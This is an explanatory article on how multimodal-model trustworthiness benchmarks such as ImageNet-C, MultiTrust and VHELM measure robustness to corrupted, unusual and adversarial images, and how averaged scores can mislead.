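# Image corruption as one part of trustworthiness evaluations for multimodal models

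## What does it mean to score image robustness as one part of trustworthiness?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call it a vision-language model (VLM), a large vision-language model (LVLM), or a multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use these models to answer questions about photographs and write captions, and roboticists build them into robots.

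A trustworthiness suite is a set of tests that grades a model on several qualities, typically safety, fairness, truthfulness, privacy and robustness. Robustness means, roughly, that the model keeps giving right answers when its input changes in a way that should not affect the answer. For a model that takes images, the change might be blur or fog in a photograph. Researchers apply the word to several kinds of change, in text as well as in images, and a model that scores well on one kind may not score well on another.

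### Corrupted, unusual and adversarial images

A tester shows a multimodal model a clear daylight photograph of a yellow school bus and asks, "What kind of vehicle is this?" The tester can make this task harder in three quite different ways.

An image corruption is a non-malicious degradation, such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise or heavy JPEG compression, that leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, adding fog to a photo of a school bus makes the bus harder to make out, but it is still a school bus. The fog also does not depend on which model is being tested.

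The tester could also keep the image quality the same and replace the photograph with a pencil sketch of the bus, a tattoo of it or an infrared scan. These are out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are rare in the model's training data. If the model fails on a sharp sketch, the likely cause is unfamiliarity.

An adversarial image is a photograph that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. The attacker uses an optimisation program that finds small pixel changes that would increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats until the model's answer changes. In Popular Science's *Fooling the machine*, Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on such attacks, described a photograph that people still plainly see as a school bus but a classifier labels an ostrich.

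The statistical distinction between corruption and attack comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each one occurs in the world. It defines adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that a small change, tailored to that classifier, can force. A classifier can improve on one measure without improving on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network whose defence against adversarial images had already been broken by other researchers. On sequences of slightly altered pictures (noise, blur, snow and the like), the defended network still flipped its answer about 41% less often than the undefended one.

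The border between corrupted and out-of-distribution (OOD) images is less clear, because it depends on the model's training data. In 2019 a blurred picture was OOD for most classifiers, since they were trained on clean photographs. Models now learn from enormous collections of web images that contain plenty of blur and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between the standard corrupted images and LAION, one such collection, with a larger distance meaning the image sets are less alike. The distance was about 40 for the standard corruptions and about 70 for six deliberately bizarre distortions of their own, including mosaics built from other pictures and checkerboards of light and dark. They conclude that most of the familiar corruptions are no longer OOD for models with web-scale training. So an "OOD robustness" score doesn't directly measure robustness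 to blur and fog, and it has become a worse proxy for it over time.

### The ImageNet-C recipe

The standard corruptions in that comparison are those of ImageNet-C, the dataset that Hendrycks and Dietterich released with their 2019 paper. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for object recognition, and ran each through 15 types of computer-generated corruption:

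- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, since a network that had would look more robust than it is, and supplied four extra types for development. The score gives all 15 types equal weight, so frost on the lens counts for as much as JPEG compression, which is surely more common in practice.

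Researchers have since applied the recipe to multimodal models. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts it into a fixed test protocol, separate from adversarial testing. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest multimodal version so far, with 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three severities, for 133 settings in all. These include rotations, watermarks and changes of resolution as well as fog and noise. The original recipe's assumption that more severe settings are harder did not hold up very well. Across nine models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on a general test of visual understanding by about 8 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6.

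### Two scores that can disagree

Once a tester has clean and corrupted versions of the same images, there are two natural ways to report the result. Accuracy under corruption is the share of questions that the model answers correctly when it gets the corrupted image, with the wording of the question held fixed. The robustness drop is the difference:

robustness drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on the same images after corruption

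These can rank two models in opposite order. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| B | 70% | 68% | 2 points |

Model A is the better one to use in fog because it answers more questions correctly there, but fog hardly changes Model B's results. Either model could rank first for "robustness", depending on whether the tester reports accuracy in fog or how much fog changes accuracy.

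In the first paper on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network's errors on corrupted images relative to AlexNet, a 2012 classifier whose score they set at 100 (lower is better). ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7, apparently a large gain. They also calculated a second score, subtracting each network's errors on clean images before comparing it with AlexNet, so that only the deterioration counted. On this score ResNet-50 got 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because it was more accurate overall.

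A small drop can also mean that a model was not using the image much. Saxena and colleagues guard against this by asking the same questions without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, Qwen3-VL-4B got 31.5% right with clean images and lost 7.4 points under the most damaging of the 133 alterations. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B started at 40.7% and lost 14.5 points. The small model's drop was about half as large, but it had only about seven points to lose, since it scored 24.4% with no image. Subtracting the drops puts the small model at 24.1% and the larger one at 26.2% after their worst alterations. That difference is about eleven answers out of 532 and may be chance.

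The right measure depends on what the reader needs to know. Accuracy under corruption is more useful for choosing a model for a foggy port, while the drop in accuracy, preferably reported next to the clean score, helps in judging whether the clean-image score can be relied on outside the laboratory.

### How a suite turns tests into grades

Most of the vocabulary of trustworthiness suites comes from HELM, a Stanford project for text-only language models (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*). The smallest unit is a scenario, which pairs one dataset with one task, such as answering questions about a set of photographs. The tester puts each question to every model in the same way and scores the answers with a metric, such as the share that match the reference answer. A model's score on the scenario is its average over all questions. Several scenarios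 make up an aspect, which is one of the qualities the suite grades, and some suites divide their aspects into sub-aspects. The suite may also merge everything into a composite score, one number or rank per model, either by averaging or by counting how often each model beats the others (the "mean win rate").

Each merging step hides something. A good illustration is the OOD robustness grade of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, a suite that graded OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and several open models. It is the plain average of four numbers, all of them from text:

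1. accuracy on sentences in an unusual style, such as Shakespearean English
2. reliability on questions about events too recent for the training data
3. accuracy when the worked examples in the prompt are in an unusual style
4. accuracy when the worked examples come from an unrelated subject

Wang and colleagues compute the reliability figure as the refusal rate plus the accuracy on the answered questions multiplied by the share answered. A model that declines 60% of the questions and gets half of the others right scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a model that declines every question gets the maximum score of 1. That is defensible, because admitting ignorance is better than inventing an answer, but a quarter of the robustness grade therefore rewards caution. GPT-4's 87.55 for OOD robustness in 2023, the highest of the eight models compared, reflected both how well it handled unusual prose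 and how readily it said "I don't know".

No model came first on everything. GPT-4 had the lowest fairness grade of the eight, 63.67, while four smaller open models had 100. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness grade in their suite also goes with weaker prediction.

### Why robustness sits beside safety and fairness

HELM and DecodingTrust are the main forerunners of the multimodal suites, and both included robustness. HELM applied seven kinds of measurement (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency) to 16 core scenarios, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. To measure robustness, it made small edits to each question, such as typos and changes of capitalisation, and recorded the model's worst result across the versions. One model from Microsoft and NVIDIA fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on a set of questions about stories. HELM reports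 the second number as the robustness score, so the score measures accuracy under corruption rather than the drop in accuracy.

The evaluation leaves out two other forms of robustness. The stated reasons are that testing for a shift in the kind of data requires knowing what a model was trained on, which companies often keep private, and that a proper adversarial attack takes too many queries to run on 30 models.

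Grouping robustness with fairness is partly practical, because both can be tested by editing a question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. For much of its fairness testing, HELM rewrites questions in African American English or changes the gender of the people in them. Liang and colleagues also give a reason of principle, which is that average accuracy is often not enough to make a system useful or desirable. People want several things from a system, and measuring them on the same scenarios exposes any trade-offs.

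DecodingTrust moved the emphasis from usefulness to trust. Three of its eight perspectives cover robustness to adversarial text, unfamiliar text, and misleading examples in the prompt. The other five are toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a look back at six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, places DecodingTrust among the first holistic evaluations of commercial models. It also lists a 2024 successor, TrustLLM, which covers much the same topics and adds truthfulness, transparency and accountability.

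In May 2024, Lee, Mai and colleagues extended HELM to images in *The First Steps to Holistic Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*. They evaluated six multimodal models on only three datasets and conceded that the result was "by no means holistic". Two much larger suites followed. VHELM, from the same project, covers nine aspects, and MultiTrust covers five.

In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat truthfulness, safety and robustness as three sides of reliability. Truthfulness guards against errors, safety against harms, and robustness against unstable behaviour when conditions change. They use fairness and privacy to cover the social and ethical side, and argue that all five belong together because a flaw in any one could have serious consequences for society.

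This is a convincing reason to measure robustness. People should not trust a model with driving if it misreads road signs in the rain, even if it refuses every dangerous request. The same argument is a much weaker reason to combine the grades. If a flaw in any one aspect can do serious harm, a high mark for privacy does not make up for a low one for robustness, yet in an average the high mark offsets the low one.

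The argument also holds only if the robustness grade covers the conditions a user has in mind, and it often doesn't cover rain, blur or poor compression. *VHELM* (2024) defines robustness by harmless changes to the input text, such as typos, and the pictures it adds to test robustness are sketches and other unusual images. The robustness tests of Zhang and colleagues use artistic pictures, images from special sensors, adversarial images and altered text. Neither suite runs a standard set of synthetic corruptions like ImageNet-C. A "robustness" score may therefore involve no corrupted images, so readers who care about them have to check which datasets it uses.

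## What image shifts does MultiTrust test, and how does it score them?

MultiTrust came out in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, two other Chinese universities and the company RealAI, ran 21 multimodal models through 32 tasks and graded them on five aspects. Each aspect has two sub-aspects:

| Aspect | Sub-aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | the model's own errors; errors caused by misleading input | 7 |
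| Safety | toxic output; jailbreaking | 6 |
| Robustness | out-of-distribution (OOD); adversarial | 6 |
| Fairness | stereotypes; bias and preference | 7 |
| Privacy | awareness of private information; leakage of it | 6 |

Jailbreaking means getting a model to carry out a harmful request that it should refuse.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an extended version of the suite, defines robustness broadly, as consistency and resistance under "distribution shifts or input perturbations in both natural and adversarial scenarios". Fog or blur in a photograph is surely a natural input perturbation, so the definition includes image corruption, although the tasks don't add any.

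### The six robustness tasks

The suite numbers its robustness tasks R.1 to R.6. The first three make up the OOD sub-aspect and the last three the adversarial one.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.1 | Sketches, paintings, bad-weather photographs and other stylised images | Describe the image | Share of descriptions that name the main object |
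| R.2 | Images from special sensors, such as X-rays | Answer a question about the image | Mark out of 100 from GPT-4 |
| R.3 | Text of an unusual kind, with an image beside it | Decide whether the text is positive or negative | Accuracy |
| R.4 | Photographs altered to cause any error | Describe the image | Accuracy |
| R.5 | Photographs altered to cause one chosen error | Describe the image | Share of attacks that succeed |
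| R.6 | Text altered to cause errors, with an image beside it | Answer a language-understanding question | Accuracy |

R.3 and R.6 are essentially language tests. The text contains everything the model needs, and the accompanying image either matches the text or is irrelevant (random noise, blocks of colour or an ordinary ImageNet photograph). The tasks test whether the mere presence of an image disrupts the model's processing of the text. This does happen, so it is worth testing, but a model could pass both tasks without being able to see much.

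The other four tasks require the model to look at the image. Two of them use adversarial images, so only R.1 and R.2 could provide evidence about fog and blur.

### Stylised images and a lenient judge

The images in R.1 come from COCO-O, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in six domains: sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and photographs taken in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues use 100 images from each domain, 600 in all. The model describes each picture, and GPT-4 then judges only whether the description names the main object.

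On average, models name the object in about 88% of the pictures and about 90% of the weather photographs.

The weather figure is the closest thing in MultiTrust to a result on natural corruption. It is encouraging, but I would not put much weight on it, mostly because the judge checks so little. A model that identifies a bus on a street in heavy rain gets full marks, even if it gets the colour wrong, misses the cyclist in front and reports a second bus that isn't there. Bad weather also hides small objects, text on signs and the number of people on a pavement long before it hides a large object in the middle of the picture, and the judge doesn't check any of those smaller details.

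The weather photographs also have no matching pictures of the same scenes in clear weather. A tester can therefore report accuracy in bad weather, but not the robustness drop. A model that names 90% of the objects in the weather photographs might have named 99% of them in clear weather, or 91%. The photographs aren't graded by severity either, so a tester can't tell how thick the fog has to be before a model fails.

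A hundred images is also a small sample. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, so two models that differ by three or four points on the weather photographs may well be equally good.

The naming rule particularly affected Claude 3, Anthropic's model family of early 2024, which lost points for describing the shapes in a picture without naming the object. The judge marks such an answer wrong whether the model failed to recognise the object or recognised it and was being cautious. This matters more for corrupted images than for sketches. If fog hides most of a vehicle, "a large dark shape, possibly a vehicle" is arguably a better description than a confident guess, but it would probably score zero. DecodingTrust, the text-only forerunner, gave credit for declining to answer. Both suites report "OOD robustness", but a cautious model would do better on DecodingTrust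 than on MultiTrust for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

### Sensor images

R.2 is much harder. Its images come from BenchLMM, which tests multimodal models on unfamiliar image styles. BenchLMM has 15 task scenarios and about 2,300 image-text pairs, and MultiTrust uses the part with images from special sensors. The model answers a question, and GPT-4 scores the answer. The average score is 47 out of 100.

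Sensor images may not explain all of the fall from 88 to 47, because the two tasks also ask for different things. One asks for a description and gives full marks for a single correct noun, while the other asks specific questions, some of which need specialist knowledge, such as how to read an X-ray. A low score may therefore come from an unfamiliar kind of image, a hard question or missing knowledge, and the score doesn't separate these causes. Poor image quality could also lower the score, but the task doesn't vary it.

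GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, refused to answer the X-ray questions, so Zhang and colleagues left them out and averaged its scores over the remaining image types. This is defensible because a refusal isn't evidence that the model misread the picture. But it means GPT-4V was scored on a different set of questions from the other models, and on an easier set if X-rays are harder than the average sensor image.

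The way refusals are scored can change a model's average substantially. Suppose a model scores 60 on each of four types of sensor image and refuses to answer on a fifth. Leaving out the fifth type gives an average of 60, while counting the refusals as wrong answers gives 48. Neither average is a good estimate of how well the model can read the fifth type.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with human ratings on a sample of answers from the sensor task and found a high correlation of 0.91. They cite this in support of GPT-based scoring in general. It is decent evidence that GPT-4 marks answers about sensor images much as people would, but weaker evidence about R.1, where GPT-4 makes a yes-or-no decision about a description. The trouble with Claude 3 in R.1 also came from the marking rule itself, and a human following that rule would have taken off the same points.

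### The formula for the OOD score

The OOD score is a plain average of the first three tasks:

OOD score = (stylised images + sensor images + OOD text) / 3

InstructBLIP, an early open model, scored 88.7 on stylised images, 41.8 on sensor images and 91.7 on OOD text. Its OOD score is therefore

(88.7 + 41.8 + 91.7) / 3 = 74.07

The published figure is 74.08, and the difference is presumably rounding.

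Without the text task, InstructBLIP's average over the two image tasks would be 65.25, almost nine points lower. A reader who takes 74 as a measure of how well the model handles unusual images will therefore overestimate it.

The formula also leaves very little room for weather. Weather photographs are a sixth of R.1, and R.1 is a third of the OOD score, so they determine one eighteenth of it, or about 5.6%. Suppose that a model's accuracy on them halved, from 90% to 45%. Its score on stylised images would fall by 7.5 points and its OOD score by only 2.5. A model could become close to useless in snow and still look much the same in this column. (The OOD score is itself only one of ten sub-aspects in the overall average.)

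### Adversarial images

The results on adversarial images look completely different. R.4 uses untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong description, and R.5 uses targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong description that the attacker has chosen. In both, the attacker prepares the images using other models and relies on them also causing errors in the model under test. This allows testing of commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

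Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks lowered accuracy by 78.5 percentage points on average. Some models fell from above 90% accuracy to below 20%. In the targeted task, several models, including Alibaba's commercial model Qwen-VL-Plus, gave the attacker's chosen description more than half the time.

R.4 is the only image task in the robustness aspect that compares a model's accuracy before and after an alteration, so it measures a drop in accuracy. The alteration is an attack, though, and a fall of 78.5 points under attack doesn't imply a similar fall under fog or other weather.

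Attacks could also do more harm than the adversarial scores show, because the images were tailored to the stand-ins and not to the model under test. A model may resist them partly because it is built differently from the stand-ins. Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, held up much better than most. Zhang and colleagues note that both have larger, specialised visual encoders (the part of the model that turns an image into numbers for the language model), which seems to make attacks carry over less well. They suggest that commercial models may also filter noise out of their inputs. Both explanations are plausible, but neither larger encoders nor filtering would necessarily protect a model from images tailored to it.

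### MultiTrust-X

The extended suite, MultiTrust-X, appeared in August 2025. It adds nine models, for a total of 30 (seven proprietary and 23 open), and a study of eight methods meant to make models more trustworthy. It keeps the same 32 tasks, including all six robustness tasks, so it adds no tests of blur, noise or compression.

GPT-4V came first overall with 78.28 out of 100, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 76.70 and GPT-4o with 76.61. The best open model on release was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, with 66.29. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

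The OOD scores don't separate models very well, and Zhang and colleagues call the differences insignificant. The adversarial scores separate them better. Two open models, GLM-4v-9B and Qwen2-VL-Chat, have nearly equal OOD scores of 78.37 and 78.97, but their adversarial scores are 70.85 and 38.97. A combined robustness grade would make GLM-4v-9B look far more robust without showing that the whole difference comes from adversarial inputs.

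### Methods that raise one score and lower another

Zhang and colleagues applied the eight methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model. Two of the methods target hallucination, meaning invented content. RLAIF-V trains the model on feedback from another AI, and VCD changes how the model picks its words. FARECLIP and SimCLIP replace the visual encoder with an adversarially trained one. The other four target safety. VLGuard and SPA-VL are training datasets, while ECSO and ETA work when the model is used, without changing its parameters.

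| Method | OOD | Adversarial | Own errors | Misleading input | Jailbreaking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 74.12 | 28.45 | 54.06 | 48.41 | 37.37 | 48.45 |
| RLAIF-V | 70.80 | 37.32 | 50.44 | 38.40 | 56.39 | 55.36 |
| VCD | 75.59 | 29.75 | 52.64 | 39.75 | 28.53 | 45.53 |
| FARECLIP | 63.92 | 75.00 | 45.56 | 35.29 | 45.40 | 50.24 |
| SimCLIP | 64.54 | 76.42 | 45.29 | 36.61 | 34.58 | 50.06 |
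| VLGuard | 75.54 | 34.44 | 47.95 | 38.75 | 97.63 | 67.40 |
| SPA-VL | 73.75 | 29.57 | 48.05 | 40.31 | 91.82 | 66.03 |
| ECSO | 74.11 | 31.01 | 51.89 | 38.37 | 59.20 | 50.92 |
| ETA | 73.45 | 32.05 | 51.10 | 39.02 | 74.14 | 55.49 |

Higher scores are better in every column. "Own errors" and "misleading input" are the two parts of truthfulness, and the overall score also includes sub-aspects not shown in the table.

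FARECLIP is the clearest case of a trade-off. It raises the adversarial score from 28.45 to 75.00 but lowers the OOD score from 74.12 to 63.92. Both scores measure robustness, and averaging them would show a rise from about 51 to about 69, hiding the model's decline on the OOD half, which contains the sketches and weather photographs. Both truthfulness scores fall as well. Zhang and colleagues explain that the tougher encoders pass less visual detail to the language model, which hurts tasks that depend on perception.

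The overall score rises from 48.45 to 50.24 with FARECLIP, but only because the adversarial sub-aspect improves. The average of the other nine sub-aspects falls from 50.7 to 47.5.

MultiTrust-X doesn't test the new FARECLIP encoder on corrupted images, so it's unclear how well it would handle them. Its loss of visual detail might make it harder to read a sign through rain. But the adversarially defended network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested was steadier than an undefended one on noise, blur and snow.

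The safety methods barely change the OOD score. VLGuard raises the jailbreaking score from 37.37 to 97.63 but changes the OOD score by less than 1.5 points. On the stylised images alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 92.00 by itself, 90.33 with ECSO and 89.33 with ETA. It described ten fewer of the 600 images correctly with ECSO and sixteen fewer with ETA.

The scores for misleading input may be unreliable. All eight methods lower them by between 8 and 13 points, including ECSO, which barely changes most other scores. It would be a strange coincidence if eight such different methods all had such similar effects. Perhaps the unmodified model's score comes from an earlier run with slightly different settings. The OOD column doesn't show this pattern (ECSO's score there is within 0.01 of the original), so the comparison between FARECLIP and the unmodified model looks more reliable on OOD than on misleading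 input.

VCD is the only one of the eight methods that uses corrupted images. For each word, it compares the model's predictions for the clean picture with those for a corrupted copy, and favours words that depend on the clean one. The idea is that a word the model would also produce from the corrupted copy is more likely to be a guess. VCD uses corruption to reduce hallucination, not to test whether the model can cope when the user's own picture is poor. In this study it raised the OOD score by 1.5 points and lowered the overall score by almost three.

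Zhang and colleagues then combined what had worked into a method called Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA). They had GPT-4o add a chain of reasoning before each answer in VLGuard's safety examples, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the result. For a second version, RESA-R, they also replaced the model's encoder with FARECLIP.

| Model | OOD | Adversarial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.12 | 28.45 | 48.45 |
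| RESA | 66.71 | 33.81 | 65.25 |
| RESA-R | 59.83 | 76.04 | 69.66 |

RESA-R has the highest overall score of any open model in the comparison, more than three points above Phi-3.5-Vision, but its OOD score is 14 points below that of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model it started from. About half of that loss came with the new training and half with the new encoder. Adding 10,000 general-purpose examples to the training improved truthfulness but not the OOD score, which was then 56.47 with the new encoder. Since a third of the OOD score is based on text, some of the loss may be unrelated to images, though a change of visual encoder would most naturally affect the image tasks. Someone who chose RESA-R for its overall rank could easily get a model that is worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B at describing unusual pictures.

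### The state of the leaderboard

The 2025 paper has the latest full set of results. The project's website has a leaderboard, but in March 2026 its heading still read "Updating...". As of November 2025, the latest news in the code repository for MultiTrust (2024) was the release of the full data on 17 July 2024, ten days after results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Phi-3 were announced there.

The repository contains scripts for all 32 tasks, so anyone can run the tests on a current model. The results may not be directly comparable with the published ones, because the maintainers have updated the software to support newer models. They direct people who want to reproduce the original results precisely to an older version of the code. Several tasks also depend on commercial services, which can change or disappear, and a different version of GPT-4 might mark the same descriptions differently.

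## What does VHELM count as robustness?

VHELM, a Stanford-led benchmark, covers nine aspects: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. It adds few new questions to the 21 existing datasets it collects, and it assigns each dataset, or parts of it, to an aspect. What the robustness score measures therefore depends on which datasets VHELM assigns to robustness and what they contain.

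VHELM tested 22 models from six developers, finishing in September 2024. Each model answered at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions per scenario, with no worked examples in the prompt (a "zero-shot" test). In most scenarios, a program checks whether the answer matches the reference answer. In a few, a second AI model, Prometheus-Vision, rates how close the two are on a scale of 1 to 5.

*VHELM* gives no error bars, on the grounds that repeating the runs would cost too much. By a rough calculation, a score of 85% on 1,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between models may well be due to chance.

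### Four scenarios and a definition that fits two

Two of the four robustness scenarios go beyond VHELM's text-only definition:

| Scenario | What makes the question harder | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 with typos | Misspelled question | Match with the reference |
| A-OKVQA with typos | Misspelled question | Match with the reference |
| Unicorn | Unusual kind of picture | Match with the reference |
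| Bingo | Misleading question, several similar pictures together, or a picture that contradicts common knowledge | Mark from 1 to 5 |

*VHELM* calls sketches and uncommon images "visual perturbations" in its discussion of results. This is a loose use of the term, because the images have not been altered.

### Typos

VQAv2 contains questions about everyday photographs, and A-OKVQA contains questions that also require general knowledge. VHELM adds misspellings to the questions ("Where is tjhe horse?") but doesn't change the photographs. Because every altered question has an original to compare it with, VHELM can report a robustness drop for these two datasets, which it doesn't do for Unicorn or Bingo.

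The median model lost about 4.5 points on VQAv2 and 1.5 on A-OKVQA. GPT-4o's August 2024 version, for instance, fell from 80.7% to 78.7% on VQAv2. The team concluded that models are generally robust to minor typos. That is fair for A-OKVQA but slightly overstated for VQAv2, where seven of the 22 models lost more than six points and Palmyra Vision, from the company Writer, lost 11.1. The A-OKVQA edits may also be gentler, since the example printed in *VHELM* only changes the question's first letter to lower case.

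Those medians include one correction. In the published table, Gemini 1.5 Flash 001 loses 18.3 points to typos on VQAv2, while Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 gains 3.1. The two models' scores look swapped. With them swapped back, Flash loses 4.5 points, the same as its preview version, and the two models' A-OKVQA results no longer look odd.

### Unusual photographs in Unicorn

*How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unicorn. Its two main parts are OODCV-VQA, which uses photographs, and Sketchy-VQA, which uses simple line drawings. Each has a harder variant.

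It isn't clear whether VHELM uses OODCV-VQA, Sketchy-VQA or both. Its main table lists both, but its appendix says that it uses only OODCV-VQA and then gives a question about a sketch of a ship as the example. Tu and colleagues found that models had trouble with even yes-or-no questions about sketches, so if VHELM includes sketches, a low score could come from them and be weak evidence of how a model handles photographs.

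The photographs in OODCV-VQA come from *OOD-CV* (2021), a benchmark of real images that vary in the object's shape, pose, texture and surroundings, and in the weather. OODCV-VQA also has a category for partly hidden objects, a factor that *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) added.

| Category in OODCV-VQA | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual texture | 712 | 16.8% |
| Ordinary photographs | 663 | 15.6% |
| Unusual shape | 655 | 15.4% |
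| Unusual surroundings | 582 | 13.7% |
| Unusual pose | 574 | 13.5% |
| Weather | 558 | 13.1% |
| Partly hidden object | 500 | 11.8% |

Weather is the only category close to image corruption. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 130 weather questions, and *VHELM* reports no separate score for them. More questions are about ordinary photographs than about weather.

VHELM's robustness questions are better than MultiTrust's in one way. About two thirds ask the model to count objects, not just name the main one, so fog that hides one of three cars can make the model answer wrongly.

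The answers are badly balanced, however. All 1,400 yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", and the right count is zero for 31.6% of the 2,844 counting questions. A program that never opened the pictures, and always answered "yes" or "0" as appropriate, would score

(1,400 + 0.316 × 2,844) / 4,244 = 54.2%

Two of the 21 models that Tu and colleagues tested in 2023 scored almost exactly that, PandaGPT with 54.8% and Fuyu with 54.4%. Tu and colleagues also wrote a variant in which each question supposes a change to the scene, such as the removal of the object, that makes the right answer "no". Both models scored about 2% on these yes-or-no questions. Tu and colleagues concluded that both models tend to say "yes" by default.

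The imbalance also weakens one of their main findings, that models understand unusual images well. Part of the evidence is that nearly every model got more than 95% of the original yes-or-no questions right, but a model could do that by answering yes every time. The counting scores are more informative and were much lower, between 31% and 66% for the open models.

In VHELM's run, Unicorn accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 88.6%, with Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring highest. The August version of GPT-4o got 82.9%, and the May version, for which *VHELM* reports a 100% win rate on robustness, got 81.5%. Claude 3 Opus got 52.5%. If the appendix is right that Unicorn means OODCV-VQA alone, that is slightly below the score of the program that answers without seeing the images. All of these models have since been superseded, so their ranking matters less now than what the scenario rewards.

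### Misleading questions and altered pictures in Bingo

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*, built Bingo to study hallucination. They collected 190 cases in which GPT-4V failed and 131 in which it succeeded, and sorted them by apparent cause. VHELM divides the resulting dataset among three aspects. Questions about different regions of the world go to fairness, and questions about text in different languages go to multilinguality. The remaining 186 questions count as robustness and come in three kinds:

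- **Pictures that contradict common knowledge (64 questions).** One shows Little Red Riding Hood as a boy, and another shows the solar system with Saturn missing.
- **Similar pictures combined into one (56 questions).** The model has to tell them apart.
- **Leading questions (66 questions).** The user asserts something about the picture, such as that two squares are "not the same color, right?", and the model has to check it.

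GPT-4V did very badly on all three. In October 2023 it got 9.4% right on pictures that contradict common knowledge, compared with 90.6% on pictures that agree with it. It got 12.1% right when leading questions suggested a wrong answer, compared with 96.2% when they didn't. The model would fail far less often in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues built the benchmark around failures they had already found.

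Bingo's altered pictures are nearly the opposite of corrupted ones, because turning Little Red Riding Hood into a boy changes the right answer. Cui and colleagues attribute 93.1% of GPT-4V's errors on such pictures to its relying on known facts over the image. This reliance might help in fog, where a model that sees only half of a familiar object can often fill in the rest from experience. A high Bingo score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles blur or fog well, and a model with a high score could even handle them worse.

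GPT-4o mini has the highest Bingo mark in VHELM's robustness table, 3.78 out of 5. The August version of GPT-4o is fifth with 3.60, although *VHELM* says in its discussion that Bingo confirms the model's "dominant position". Small differences between these marks deserve little attention, because there are fewer than 200 questions and the AI judge makes mistakes. *VHELM* shows two of them. When asked what was in a photograph, GPT-4o correctly described a crumpled KFC bag with Chinese writing on it but didn't explain what the writing meant, and the judge gave it a 1, the mark for not following instructions. The judge also gave GPT-4o a 4, which is supposed to mean a nearly perfect answer, for a wrong chess move.

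### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of the lowest robustness scores probably reflect a failure to follow the answer format more than a lack of robustness. VHELM often requires a model to reply with only the letter of the right option. A model that writes "Yes, there is a bus in the picture" gets no credit because the scoring program finds no match. The VHELM team read answers from the open models and found that many didn't follow the required format and wrote long sentences.

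The results for six of the models, in per cent except for Bingo, show how much this can matter:

| Model | VQAv2 | VQAv2 with typos | Unicorn | Bingo (1–5) | VizWiz | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.7 | 78.7 | 82.9 | 3.60 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (preview) | 81.9 | 77.4 | 88.6 | 3.10 | 70.7 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 3.70 | 61.3 | 79.8 |
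| IDEFICS 2 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 62.9 | 1.69 | 64.3 | 88.9 |
| PaliGemma 448 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 20.8 | 1.32 | 82.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.49 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.6% on Unicorn. Tu and colleagues had tested the same model on OODCV-VQA, where it scored 76.1%, the best of their 20 open models. The model also scored zero on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would get about half right, so a failure to see the images can't alone explain the result. On Bingo, where the judge accepts full sentences, it beat both IDEFICS 2 and PaliGemma.

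The typo columns make the problem plainer still. Qwen-VL-Chat lost no accuracy at all to typos, because it had almost none to lose.

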